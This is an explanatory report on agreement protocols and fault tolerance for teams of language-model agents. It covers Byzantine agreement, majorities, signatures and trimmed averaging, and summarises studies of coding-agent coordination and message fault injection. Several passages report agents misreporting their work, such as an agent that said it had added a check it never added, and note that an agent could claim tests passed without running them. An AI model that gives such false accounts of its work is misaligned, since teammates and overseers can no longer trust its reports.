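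Suppose three agents vote on whether to merge a change. If all vote no, the decision must be no, and if all vote yes, it must be yes. Now change the votes one at a time:

no-no-no → yes-no-no → yes-yes-no → yes-yes-yes.

The outcome must change somewhere along this list. Suppose it changes between the second and third cases, which differ only in agent 2's vote. If agent 2 crashes before sending anything, the other two agents can't tell these cases apart, so they must decide the same way in both. So in at least one of these two cases, the votes alone don't settle the outcome.

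Some series of message delays can postpone the agents' decision forever, though such a series may be very unlikely. For the decision to become final, the order in which two messages arrive would have to settle it at some point. If the messages go to different agents, their order makes no difference, so they must go to the same agent. But if that agent then stops sending messages, the others don't know which message it received first, and they still have to decide in case it has crashed. The order therefore can't have settled the decision.

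### Timeouts, coins and majorities

When there is no limit on how long a reply can take, agents can use a timeout to guess whether a teammate has crashed. For example, they could treat a teammate as crashed after 60 seconds of silence. If the teammate's model takes 90 seconds to answer, the guess is wrong, and two agents may both act as leader. Practical protocols therefore use timeouts to decide when to try again, and require majority agreement to prevent conflicting decisions.

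*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes that two such protocols, Paxos and Raft, need 2*f* + 1 agents to survive *f* crashes. Both require a majority to agree before the team acts, which keeps a split team from acting twice. After *f* crashes, the remaining *f* + 1 agents are still a majority of the original team, whereas a team of 2*f* would be left with only half. Any two majorities share at least one member, who can report what the earlier group decided.

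Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 in a team of five approve A's claim to a task, and then 1 and 2 stop responding. After a timeout, agent 4 asks 3 and 5 to approve B's claim. Agent 3 reports the earlier approval, so the group keeps A's claim. According to *Agora* (2026), databases, storage systems and cluster managers widely use protocols that survive crashes.

Randomness is another way to remove the endless runs. If two agents are stuck with opposite proposals and each flips a coin to choose one, they match half the time. The chance that they still differ after 20 tries is about one in a million. Even the worst timing can't depend on the results of future flips. Ten agents flipping separate coins, however, all match only once in 512 tries on average, so a large team needs a shared coin or another way to break ties.

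None of these methods helps both sides of a broken network. Suppose agents 1 to 3 have lost contact with agents 4 and 5, and all five keep copies of a list of claimed tasks. Agent 1 records a claim to task 7, and a developer then asks agent 4 whether task 7 is free. Agent 4 has received the same messages as it would have if nobody had claimed the task. If it answers "free", the system gives up consistency, the guarantee that every answer reflects the latest completed change. If it waits for the link to return, the system gives up availability, the guarantee that every running agent answers requests. Availability may be worth doing a task twice, but it probably isn't worth paying an invoice twice.

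### How many rounds agreement takes

Crashes can delay agreement even when every message arrives within a known time. Suppose that in each round, agents send one another every value they have heard so far, and at the end each agent adopts the smallest value it has. Agent 1 starts with 0 and all the others start with 1. Agent 1 crashes during the first round, after sending its value only to agent 2. If the agents stopped after that round, agent 2 would choose 0 and the others would choose 1.

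In the second round, agent 2 can pass on the 0, unless it also crashes after telling only agent 3. Each crash can keep the 0 from some survivors for one more round, so after *f* rounds with *f* crashes, the survivors may still know different values. Out of *f* + 1 rounds, at least one has no crash, and after it all running agents know the same values. Every protocol needs at least *f* + 1 rounds in the worst case, as long as at least two agents survive.

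A team that must survive three crashes may therefore need four rounds. That takes two minutes if each round requires a 30-second model call, but well under a second if ordinary programs exchange the values for the agents.

Leaving agreement to ordinary programs may also be more reliable. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents on small Qwen3 models to agree on a number. All agents could talk to one another in regular rounds, and none had a preference about which number was chosen. They often failed even when no agent was trying to disrupt them, and larger groups did worse. Most failed groups did not finish reaching agreement, rather than agreeing on a corrupted value. With no faulty agents, the rule "adopt the smallest proposal" would have produced agreement after one round. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested groups that included lying agents and likewise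 found that prompted agents can fail to agree where classical algorithms guarantee agreement.

### Claiming a shared resource

In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork, none can pick up a second, and they deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on this problem, with 20 to 30 runs per condition.

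When the agents acted simultaneously and without messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13%. Identical agents that reason the same way tend to reach for a fork at the same moment, and choosing at random makes this less likely.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini:

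| Change | Deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to think about what others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait at random before reaching | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages hardly helped, because all the agents announced their plans at once and none of them could respond to a clash before acting. Three rounds gave them time to adjust, but they then did what they had announced only 76% of the time. The extra rounds took four to five times as many model calls.

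The fixed order needed no messages and produced the most meals. Even-numbered agents reached for the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents reached for the left. Agents 2 and 3 therefore reached for the same fork and one of them was left without a fork, so the agents could not form a full circle in which each waited for the next.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. That conclusion is too strong, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini had very different results under the same protocol, and the changes in the table were tested only on Gemini. Their definition of deadlock also includes any moment when every fork is held and no agent has two, even if an agent might have put one down in the next step.

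Agents that share a to-do list can claim a task by writing their name next to it. Halpern and Moses point out that if everything agents know comes from a common memory, any fact one of them knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents get this benefit only if they read the list before they act.

A claim also needs an expiry time in case its owner crashes. If A claims a task for ten minutes but takes longer, B may take over just before A finishes. To prevent two results, the list can give each claim a higher number than the last, and the repository can reject work with an old number.

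In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) tested his own tool, which stores agents' claims on tasks in a shared log inside Git. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. The tool has no central server, so agents that lose contact with one another could presumably still claim the same task before their copies of the log merge.

### Code written in parallel

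Merging code doesn't require the certainty that the noon switch does, because the changes can go in one after the other. If A's change reaches the shared branch first, the server can reject B's until B has combined the two. A lost message only causes another attempt. But the server can't check whether the combined code does what both developers wanted.

Conflicts are common when agents work at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merges of 747 pairs of changes by coding agents and found text conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* compared both types of pair within 60 repositories that had both. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the data don't establish that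 agents of different kinds work together less well.

Assigning the work beforehand helps. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 20 programming subtasks to teams of up to five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Some teams received fixed assignments, and others divided the work themselves by exchanging messages.

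| Median result | Fixed assignments | Self-organised |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Time by which the slowest agent trailed the average | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The self-organised teams sent more messages, yet the typical team was slower than a single agent. Their members overwrote one another's files and started subtasks that depended on code not yet written. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one.

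Messages alone helped little in *CooperBench* too. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed both features in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent assigned both. Khatua and colleagues found that messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise success for any of them, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating. In one case, two agents divided the lines of code correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

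Broken promises were the main cause of 32% of the failures the researchers reviewed by hand. One agent promised to add a check and reported that it had done so, but never added it. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had succeeded independently at the same rate as in the pairs, the teams' success rates would have been 57% and 47%, so adding agents seems to have created further problems.

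The outcome of agents' messages matters more than whether they have a channel. When Mediratta and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 agents that another agent was at work, joint success on contradictory tasks rose from 16% to 26%, which could be chance. When they also gave each agent the other's exact requirement and a channel, success rose to 56%, close to the 62% of a single agent with both requirements. In 85% of those conversations, the agents chose an owner for the disputed code. Teams that did so succeeded 61% of the time, and the rest 29%. In 15% of conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew. With an ordinary channel, some pairs agreed on a correct design but still failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

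The timing and content of a warning also matter. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, one agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents while a second agent wrote code that used the old field. The two changes merged cleanly but didn't work together. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged code failed in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 runs where the second agent got a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. It worked in all 15 runs where a planner told the second agent about the new field in advance and merged the first agent's change first.

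The study's author built the planner, and the planner's instructions were both earlier and more specific. A precise warning might also have worked if it had arrived before the second agent wrote its code.

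## How communication faults affect teams of language-model agents

The coding agents in these experiments had working channels, so their failures came from what they wrote, overlooked or promised. Researchers measure the harm a bad channel does through fault injection, in which they run a team on a task, run it again with a deliberately damaged message, and compare the results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in more than 29,000 runs in *When Messages Go Wrong*.

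Their 100 tasks came from five domains: online shopping, website administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, in one of three workflows:

- **Chain:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
- **Supervisor:** a supervisor instructs the worker, gets the evidence back, checks it and decides.
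- **Chain with a second path:** the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. Zhou and colleagues call this workflow "flat".

A fault could occur in the request to a worker, in the worker's observation, or in the evidence handover. If the team has to identify two book titles, for example, the request is to look for them, the observation is what the worker's tools return, and the handover contains the titles and any evidence for them.

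The main experiment compared fault-free runs with runs that had one of six faults. In one, the request never arrived. The other five affected the evidence handover: the evidence was incomplete, incorrect, replaced by an old version, delivered after its deadline, or never delivered.

The planned fault took effect in 15,882 runs across three workflows, and 80.2% of those runs failed. The failure rate was 47.0% for teams with a second path, compared with 96.7% for teams using the chain workflow and 96.8% for those using the supervisor workflow.

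These figures show what happens once a fault reaches an agent, but not how often one does, and network software hides many faults. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself in a separate set of 3,600 runs, and in 36.0% of them the agents received their messages with no recorded symptom. Corrupted packets mostly had no visible effect, presumably because the network detected and resent them. A fixed delay caused a late message in 58.3% of the runs that tested it and a timeout in the rest. Lost packets, broken connections and temporary network splits also caused timeouts, so an agent can't tell from a timeout what went wrong.

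The experiment also didn't vary how often messages failed, so it can't show whether language-model teams have a critical loss rate like the one for the leaning pole.

### Failures without a warning

If a message never arrives, the program waiting for it eventually reports an error. But if a message arrives with a paragraph missing, the program may pass it on as usual. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if, after the fault, the team fails without having rejected anything or stopped.

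They had complete records for 8,335 failures, about two-thirds of the total. Of these, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old evidence replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence late or lost | 0% |

Missing content accounted for 69.6% of silent failures. In one forum task, three required pieces of evidence disappeared from the worker's message, but the message still had a valid format and the verifier accepted it.

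Zhou and colleagues counted that run as a failure even though the team's final answer was correct, because success in tasks of this kind also required the expected evidence. That standard is reasonable for work that someone has to audit, but it means some silent failures would have looked like successes to a user who only wanted the answer, and the study doesn't report how many.

Other work supports the finding that incomplete content is unusually dangerous. AgentChaos is a tool that damages the responses agents receive from their language models, rather than the messages between agents. In tests on five agent systems, cutting responses off at 30% of their length did more harm than server errors or timeouts, which agents usually noticed and handled by retrying. Attempts to diagnose the cut-off responses were right only 4.3% of the time, and developers tended to blame the model instead.

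Agents also leave out information when the channel works perfectly. *AgentAsk* (2025) audited 824 logs of agent teams and traced most errors to agents that did their own work inaccurately or handed over unclear or incomplete information. Checking the content of handovers might fix the unclear or incomplete ones, which a better network wouldn't do, and the check would work the same way whether the sender or the channel had dropped the missing information.

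Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is hard. Liu and colleagues, who compared types of failure across communication graphs, had language models classify failures from logs. Telling a small model the team's graph type doubled its score from 0.17 to 0.35 out of 1, which is still low. Comparing a faulty run with a clean run of the same task should make the cause easier to find. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that records such pairs of runs, though users still have to compare them by hand.

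### Where the fault strikes

The same fault can be harmless at one point in a workflow and cause the team to fail at another. This table shows how often teams running on DeepSeek V4 Flash completed website administration tasks after losing a message. It includes only tasks that the teams had completed when no fault occurred.

| Workflow | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handover lost |
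|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Supervisor | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Chain with a second path | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker goes through a website step by step, so it often gets a second chance to see information it missed. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the chain and supervisor workflows in which the worker lost an observation, such as a table of orders. In 82 of them, a later table reached the worker, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. The worker has stopped browsing by the time of the evidence handover, so a message lost then is not replaced.

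In the forum, software and office tasks, by contrast, no team succeeded in any workflow when the request or the observation disappeared. The logs contain no later step at which an agent could have obtained the information again.

The second path helped only with faults at the evidence handover. Adding it to the chain raised success by 66.5 percentage points when the handover disappeared and by 42.3 points when its content was wrong. For faults at the request or the observation, it changed success by less than 0.7 points. The two paths split after the worker has produced its evidence, so an earlier fault affects both. For example, if the worker never receives the request to look for the book titles, it has nothing to send on either path.

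When a second path gave the deciding agent an intact copy of the handover, losing the whole original message could do less harm than losing part of it. In the software tasks, teams succeeded in 78.9% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, when the whole message was lost, but failed every time when only part of it was missing. After a partial loss, the verifier has already accepted incomplete evidence, which then competes with the intact copy, whereas after a total loss the deciding agent has only the intact copy. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, under which the verifier was supposed to reject the incomplete message.

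How faults rank by severity depends on the task. With a second path, altered evidence caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Missing content caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software runs to fail. In the shopping tasks, an agent could have made the purchase correctly before the fault spoiled the evidence for it. To predict the damage, a designer needs to know which facts the later steps depend on. If a handover loses one of those facts, it is no longer sufficient for the decision, even if everything else arrives.

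### What the second path measures

The "flat" team that had the 53.0% success rate is the chain with one extra link. It has the same planner, worker and verifier in the same order, so its result doesn't show that flat teams are better than hierarchical ones. A supervisor that received the worker's evidence by two routes would presumably gain as much, though Zhou and colleagues didn't test that.

The conditions of the main experiment also favoured the second path. It carried a copy of the evidence taken before the fault, so the fault could never damage that copy. Five of the six faults occurred at the evidence handover, the only point where the copy could help. If messages were lost equally often at all three points, the second path would raise success by about 22 percentage points on average, instead of about 50 (from 3.3% to 53.0%).

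The 53.0% therefore reflects the benefit of an intact spare path when most faults occur after the paths have split. A real spare path can fail too. As with repeated messages, a second copy is little help if one outage can destroy both, for example when both paths run through the same server.

The spare path also did little to reduce silent failures. Where Zhou and colleagues could compare complete records, it cut the share of runs that failed from 94.6% in the chain to 32.1%, but the share that failed silently only fell from 17.6% to 16.6%. The spare path had mostly removed failures that were easy to notice, so about half of the remaining ones were silent.

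*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) tested six systems and found that performance fell by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. This result and that of Zhou and colleagues seem to conflict, but neither refutes the other, because the studies tested different faults and used the same word, hierarchy, for different networks. The faults in the resilience paper were mistakes in what agents wrote, while Zhou and colleagues studied damage to messages in transit. In the resilience paper's hierarchical structure, one agent instructs two others that also exchange messages with each other, which may give them a chance to notice mistakes. The supervisor workflow of Zhou and colleagues has a single worker and a single path for its evidence.

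### Changing the model or the workflow

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a different model would have prevented the failures. They compared 1,408 faulted cases across all three models and all three workflows. Changing the model prevented 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while changing to the workflow with a second path prevented 19.3% to 27.0%. The two changes mostly prevented different failures.

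The small effect of changing models makes sense for lost evidence, since no model can use a message it never receives. When evidence is incomplete, a better model might detect the gap and request the rest, if the workflow allows it. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, so this result may not hold for the best ones.

In AgentChaos, faults did the most damage to MapCoder, which passes work along a fixed pipeline, with each of four language models. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by 46 to 49 percentage points, while three other multi-agent systems lost 15 to 24 points. AgentChaos reports that the ranking of the systems by points lost was the same with every model, but its own figures contradict this. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a system whose agents debate lost more than one that repeatedly revises its solutions (24.2 points against 18.5),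 but with GPT-5.2 it lost less (18.3 against 23.5).

In other experiments, the effect of faults depended heavily on the model. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three agent systems, each running on GPT-5 and then on DeepSeek-V3. They measured the share of tasks solved without a fault that each system still solved with one. When they replaced correct statements in a programming team with plausible false ones, the team still solved 45.3% of these tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 more often checked what it received against the original task.

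The order of the two models reversed when the fault was in an agent's instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 doing better than GPT-5. Jia and colleagues tested a system that answers questions about tables, in which a judge agent normally checks another agent's reasoning. They told the judge to trust that agent unconditionally, then inserted errors into the reasoning. With GPT-5, the judge obeyed, and the system still got right 6.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without the fault. The figure was 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, because the judge often ignored the instruction and checked the reasoning anyway.

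A gap of 64 percentage points between models is consistent with the small effect that Zhou and colleagues found, because the faults they studied didn't change the agents' instructions. The model matters most when the information needed to detect the error is still available and the agent has to decide whether to use it.

### Resending and removing duplicates

In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues added protections to the workflows. To handle lost requests, the system sent them again. Because the agent might already have received the first copy, the system also detected repeats and carried out each request only once. These two measures raised success from 0% to 100% for the lost and duplicated messages in this test.

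Rules like these don't depend on a language model's judgement. Jia and colleagues found that MetaGPT, a system that simulates a software company, kept more than 93% of its successes when messages were repeated, looped or misdirected, because ordinary program code filtered out the unwanted messages before any agent read them. The 80.2% failure rate came from a different fault, in which evidence was deleted on its way to an agent that needed it.

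The closest match in their experiments was a fault that removed essential facts from an agent's plan. MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes under this fault because later agents could recover the facts from a shared message pool. Camel, in which two agents take turns, kept about 67%.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the pool. MetaGPT wrote short programs, while Camel had to shop on a simulated website, where it solved only about a third of the tasks even without faults. Each task ran only once per condition, so Camel could fail by chance on a task it had solved without faults. Even when its agents had repaired a faulty tool call, they completed only about 70% to 80% of the tasks they had solved before.

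Agents working alone also cope well with errors they can see. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) made tools fail in 15% to 20% of calls, mostly with faults that a retry could fix. One type of agent lost 7.5% of its reliability, and another that also reflected on its mistakes lost 10.0%. The simpler agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective ones from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance. No agent in this test depended on a message from another, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Zhou and colleagues, but they fit the pattern that faults do less harm when agents can see them.

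### Checking evidence and fetching it again

Resending did little for incomplete or altered evidence, because the first message had arrived and nothing prompted a second one. For these faults, Zhou and colleagues added a check and a way to recover:

1. The system compares the evidence with a list of what the task requires, such as certain fields or the identity of the item.
2. If something is missing or doesn't match, it rejects the message.
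3. It then reads the information again from the original source, without repeating the action that the evidence describes.

If the evidence for an order is incomplete, for example, the system looks at the order again instead of placing a new one.

The success rate rose from 55.6% to 100% when content was missing and from 50.0% to 100% when the evidence described the wrong item. Neither protection could replace the other. Of the 106 failures without protection, resending and removing duplicates prevented 72, and the evidence check prevented only the other 34.

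In a smaller test on forum tasks, the check raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing and from 33.3% to 77.8% when content was altered. Teams also succeeded in 77.8% of runs without any fault, so the check undid the damage from the channel but didn't correct the agents' other mistakes.

Checks can be useful even when they don't change the final result. In one set of faulted runs with a second path, the team always succeeded without a check, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The check removed these errors, which matters if another program later reads the stored evidence.

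Without a formal check, agents rarely repair one another's mistakes. *MASIF* (2026) studied errors that teams absorbed without failing. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A coordinating agent intervened in 9.8% of cases, and another team member repaired the error in only 1.4%. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that a later agent will notice a missing paragraph.

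### When recovery stops working

Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy arrives intact. Zhou and colleagues extended the fault step by step to see where recovery would fail. Each entry below gives the number of successful runs out of 18, first without the protections and then with all of them.

| What the fault affected | Chain | Chain with a second path |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handover | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
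| First handover and the recovery messages | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the chain, the protections rescued every run when the recovery messages got through, but none when the fault also corrupted those messages. The second path still delivered correct evidence at that stage, but nothing worked once the fault reached that path too. In all these runs, the agents had done the task correctly but failed because no trustworthy evidence of it could reach the deciding agent.

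The number of copies therefore matters less than where each one comes from. If the worker's message has lost a fact, ten copies of it won't restore that fact, but rereading the source might. AgentChaos shows the same limit in a different setting. When it damaged every response from a model instead of only some, the more robust systems lost their advantage, and success rates fell by up to 62 percentage points.

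### The cost of checking

Zhou and colleagues compared fetching fresh evidence every time with fetching it only when the check finds something wrong. In runs without faults, fetching only when needed reduced the number of network requests per run from 13 to 11 in the chain and from 15 to 13 with a second path. Success rates and the number of model calls stayed the same.

If 1% of handovers are faulty and the check catches them all, fetching only when the check flags a problem adds an average of 0.02 requests per run, compared with two for fetching every time. This saving matters when requests are slow or expensive. Two requests to a nearby server add almost no time or expense compared with the model calls, so a team that handles payments might reasonably fetch every time.

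In these experiments, both methods fetched new evidence whenever it was needed, because the researchers knew what each message had to contain and could write the check to match. In open-ended work, nobody may have a complete list of what a message must contain. A check that requires a price will detect a missing price, but it won't detect that 49 dollars has become 94 unless it has something to compare the number with. Rereading the price on the shop's page would reveal the change, but a team that fetches evidence only when it suspects an error would have no reason to reread it.

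## False and altered messages

If a price of 49 dollars arrives as 94, someone may have altered it in transit, or the sender may have written 94. The receiver can't tell which from the number alone. Sending a second copy over another route helps if someone tampered with only the first route, because the second copy will still show 49, but it doesn't help if the sender lied, because every copy will show 94.

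A lying agent does the most damage when it tells different agents different things. Suppose agents A, B and C want to settle on the median of their readings. A has 10 and B has 20. If C tells them both 0, each has the list 0, 10, 20 and settles on 10. The lie may have changed the result, but A and B still agree. If C tells A 0 and B 30, A has 0, 10, 20 and settles on 10, while B has 10, 20, 30 and settles on 20.

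When all agents receive the same messages, they can apply any shared fixed rule and reach the same result in one round. If the rule is to take the median, the result also stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half the agents lie, so 2*f* + 1 agents can tolerate *f* liars. But an agent usually messages the team by sending a separate copy to each member, and a receiver can't see what the others got. A team needs more agents and more links to tolerate liars that send different messages to different members.

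### Why three agents can't cope with one liar

A and B could compare what C told them. They want to record the same value for C, and if C is honest, it should be the value that C sent. Here are three situations:

| Who lies | C tells A | C tells B | A tells B that C said | B tells A that C said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

When B lies, A must record 0, because C is honest and sent 0. When C lies, A receives the same messages, so it also records 0. By the same reasoning, B must record 30 when A lies and therefore also when C lies. So when C lies, A and B record different values.

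*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proves that further comparisons don't help, even if the agents exchange messages forever. The argument above follows the one in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which warns readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning and refers them to the 1980 proof.

The result extends to larger teams. Six agents, for example, can't cope with two liars. If they had a procedure that worked, three agents could run it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so the three could cope with one liar, which the earlier result rules out. In general, exact agreement despite *f* Byzantine agents requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents. Lamport and colleagues show that a looser goal, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another and of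 the ordered time, requires just as many.

With a fourth agent, D, the honest agents can outvote the liar. Each agent announces its value, and then each tells the others what it heard. Suppose C tells A 0 but tells B and D 30:

| Agent | From C directly | C's value according to the other two | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 (B), 30 (D) | 30 |
| B | 30 | 0 (A), 30 (D) | 30 |
| D | 30 | 0 (A), 30 (B) | 30 |

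If C told them three different numbers, all three would end up with the same three reports and record "no value". If C were honest and B lied about C's number, A and D would each still have two true reports out of three. Once the agents have done this for every member, they all have the same list and can take its median.

With more liars, agents also need reports about reports, which takes *f* + 1 rounds for *f* liars. For ten agents and three liars, the recursive procedure of Lamport and colleagues relays 3,609 values to agree on what one agent said, and about 36,000 to agree on what all ten said. The agents can bundle these into 360 messages. An ordinary program can easily process them, but a language model would have to read pages of statements like "agent 4 says that agent 7 says that agent 2 says".

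### How many links agreement takes

The procedure assumes that every agent can reach every other directly. In a sparser network, liars may also relay messages between honest agents. Suppose A and D are on opposite sides of a ring, and A's message travels both ways round. If it arrives as "merge" from one side and "hold" from the other, D knows that a relay lied but not which one. With a third route through different agents, D could accept the version that arrived by two of the three routes.

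To outvote *f* liars, each pair of agents without a direct link therefore needs 2*f* + 1 routes that share no relay. These routes exist if the vertex connectivity κ is at least 2*f* + 1. If κ is only 2*f*, 2*f* agents can separate two parts of the network. Half of them could lie, and the receivers couldn't tell which half. *The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) proves that agreement is possible exactly when the number of faulty agents is below a third of the team and below half the connectivity.

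For a team of ten that must allow for three faulty agents, the minimums are:

| What the faulty agents may do | Connectivity needed | Neighbours per agent, at least | Links, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agents | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Crash | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Send anything | 7 | 7 | 35 |

For 10 agents, a connectivity of 4 requires at least 10 × 4 / 2 = 20 links, because each agent needs at least four links and each link serves two agents. A connectivity of 7 likewise requires at least 10 × 7 / 2 = 35. Both minimums are achievable with the agents arranged in a circle. Linking each agent to the two nearest on either side gives 20 links and a connectivity of 4. Linking each agent to the three nearest on either side and to the one opposite gives 35 links and a connectivity of 7.

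Tolerating lying agents takes more links than tolerating crashed ones, because a crashed relay only blocks a route, while a lying relay also adds a false report that a true one has to cancel. If up to four agents might lie, even all 45 possible links in a team of 10 aren't enough, because the team would need at least 13 members.

Tampered links raise the connectivity requirement in the same way as faulty agents. In *Connectivity requirements for Byzantine Agreement under restricted types of failures*, Hadzilacos counts the two separately. With *t* faulty agents and *k* faulty links, the network must stay connected after losing *t* agents and *k* links if the faults only drop messages, or 2*t* agents and 2*k* links if they can also falsify them.

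### What a signature proves

The three-agent problem arises because an agent relaying a message can make up what the sender said. A digital signature prevents this by attaching to the message a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. A made-up or altered message fails the check.

With signatures, B can't claim that C said 30 unless C signed 30. If C sends a signed 0 to A and a signed 30 to B, A and B can show each other these messages and see that C gave two answers. Both then have the same two signed values, so a rule such as "ignore anyone who signs two answers" gives them the same result.

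Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, honest agents can agree despite any number of liars, provided the honest agents can reach one another without going through a liar. A dishonest relay can withhold a signed message but not change it, so it does no more harm to the route than a crashed relay. The team of ten with three liars therefore needs 20 links instead of 35.

Agreement may be of little use if most of the team is lying, because the liars would win any vote. In a later comment on the 1980 paper, Lamport says that 2*f* + 1 agents are needed with signatures, which is also the smallest team in which honest agents outnumber *f* liars.

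A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A coding agent can sign "all tests passed" without running them, and its teammates will then agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about a faulty radar. An agreement procedure can ensure that all the computers use the same reading, but they need more radars to find out whether anything is in the sky.

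An old message can also mislead. Yesterday's signed message that a file is free to edit still passes the signature check today, so the signed text should include a time or a sequence number.

### Discarding the extremes

Agents that only need to get close to one another can use a simpler defence than relaying reports. In each round, every agent lists the values it has, including its own, discards the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose three honest agents hold 10, 12 and 20, and a fourth agent tells them 0, 100 and 15 respectively. With *f* = 1:

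| Agent's own value | All values it has | Values it keeps | New value | New value without trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 10, 12, 20 | 10, 12 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 12, 20 | 16 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 10, 12, 15, 20 | 12, 15 | 13.5 | 14.25 |

The range of the honest agents' values has fallen from 10 to 5. In a fully linked team of four, this range at least halves every round, whatever the liar sends, so after seven rounds it is below 0.1.

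The liar can't pull the honest agents' values outside their original range. If an agent keeps a false value after trimming, it must have discarded one honest agent's value that was at least as high and another that was at least as low. Otherwise there would be more than *f* liars.

The liar can still influence where in that range the honest agents end up. Their honest average is 14, but they all move to 11 if the liar tells everyone 0, and to 16 if it tells everyone 100. Trimming also removes extreme values that are honest. When the liar says 0, all three agents discard the 20, including the agent that measured it. If that agent had the only working sensor, the team has discarded its best information.

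### Why connectivity isn't enough for trimming

In a sparse network, each agent applies the rule to what its neighbours send. For example, a network might have two groups of five agents, with each agent linked to everyone else in its own group and to one partner in the other. All the agents in one group hold 0, and all the agents in the other hold 12.

An agent in the first group sees its own 0, four more 0s from its group and one 12 from its partner. With *f* = 1, it discards the 12 and one of the 0s, and stays at 0. Agents in the second group stay at 12 for the same reason. The groups never agree, even though no agent sends a false value.

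This network has 25 links and a connectivity of 5. Removing any four agents breaks at most four of the five links between the groups, so the remaining agents stay connected. By Dolev's condition, the team could reach exact agreement despite two liars if agents relayed reports over separate routes. Under the trimming rule, each agent instead compares only what its neighbours hold, so the one neighbour with information from the other group looks like a liar.

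Trimming requires a property called robustness. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition from LeBlanc and colleagues (2013). A network is *r*-robust if, for any two groups of agents that share no members, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. In the example, every agent has only one neighbour outside its group, so the network is 1-robust.

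An agent that discards up to *f* values on each side needs at least *f* + 1 honest neighbours outside its group to be sure of keeping a value from at least one of them. Up to *f* more outside neighbours may be lying, so a (2*f* + 1)-robust network is always sufficient, which means a 3-robust network when there is one liar.

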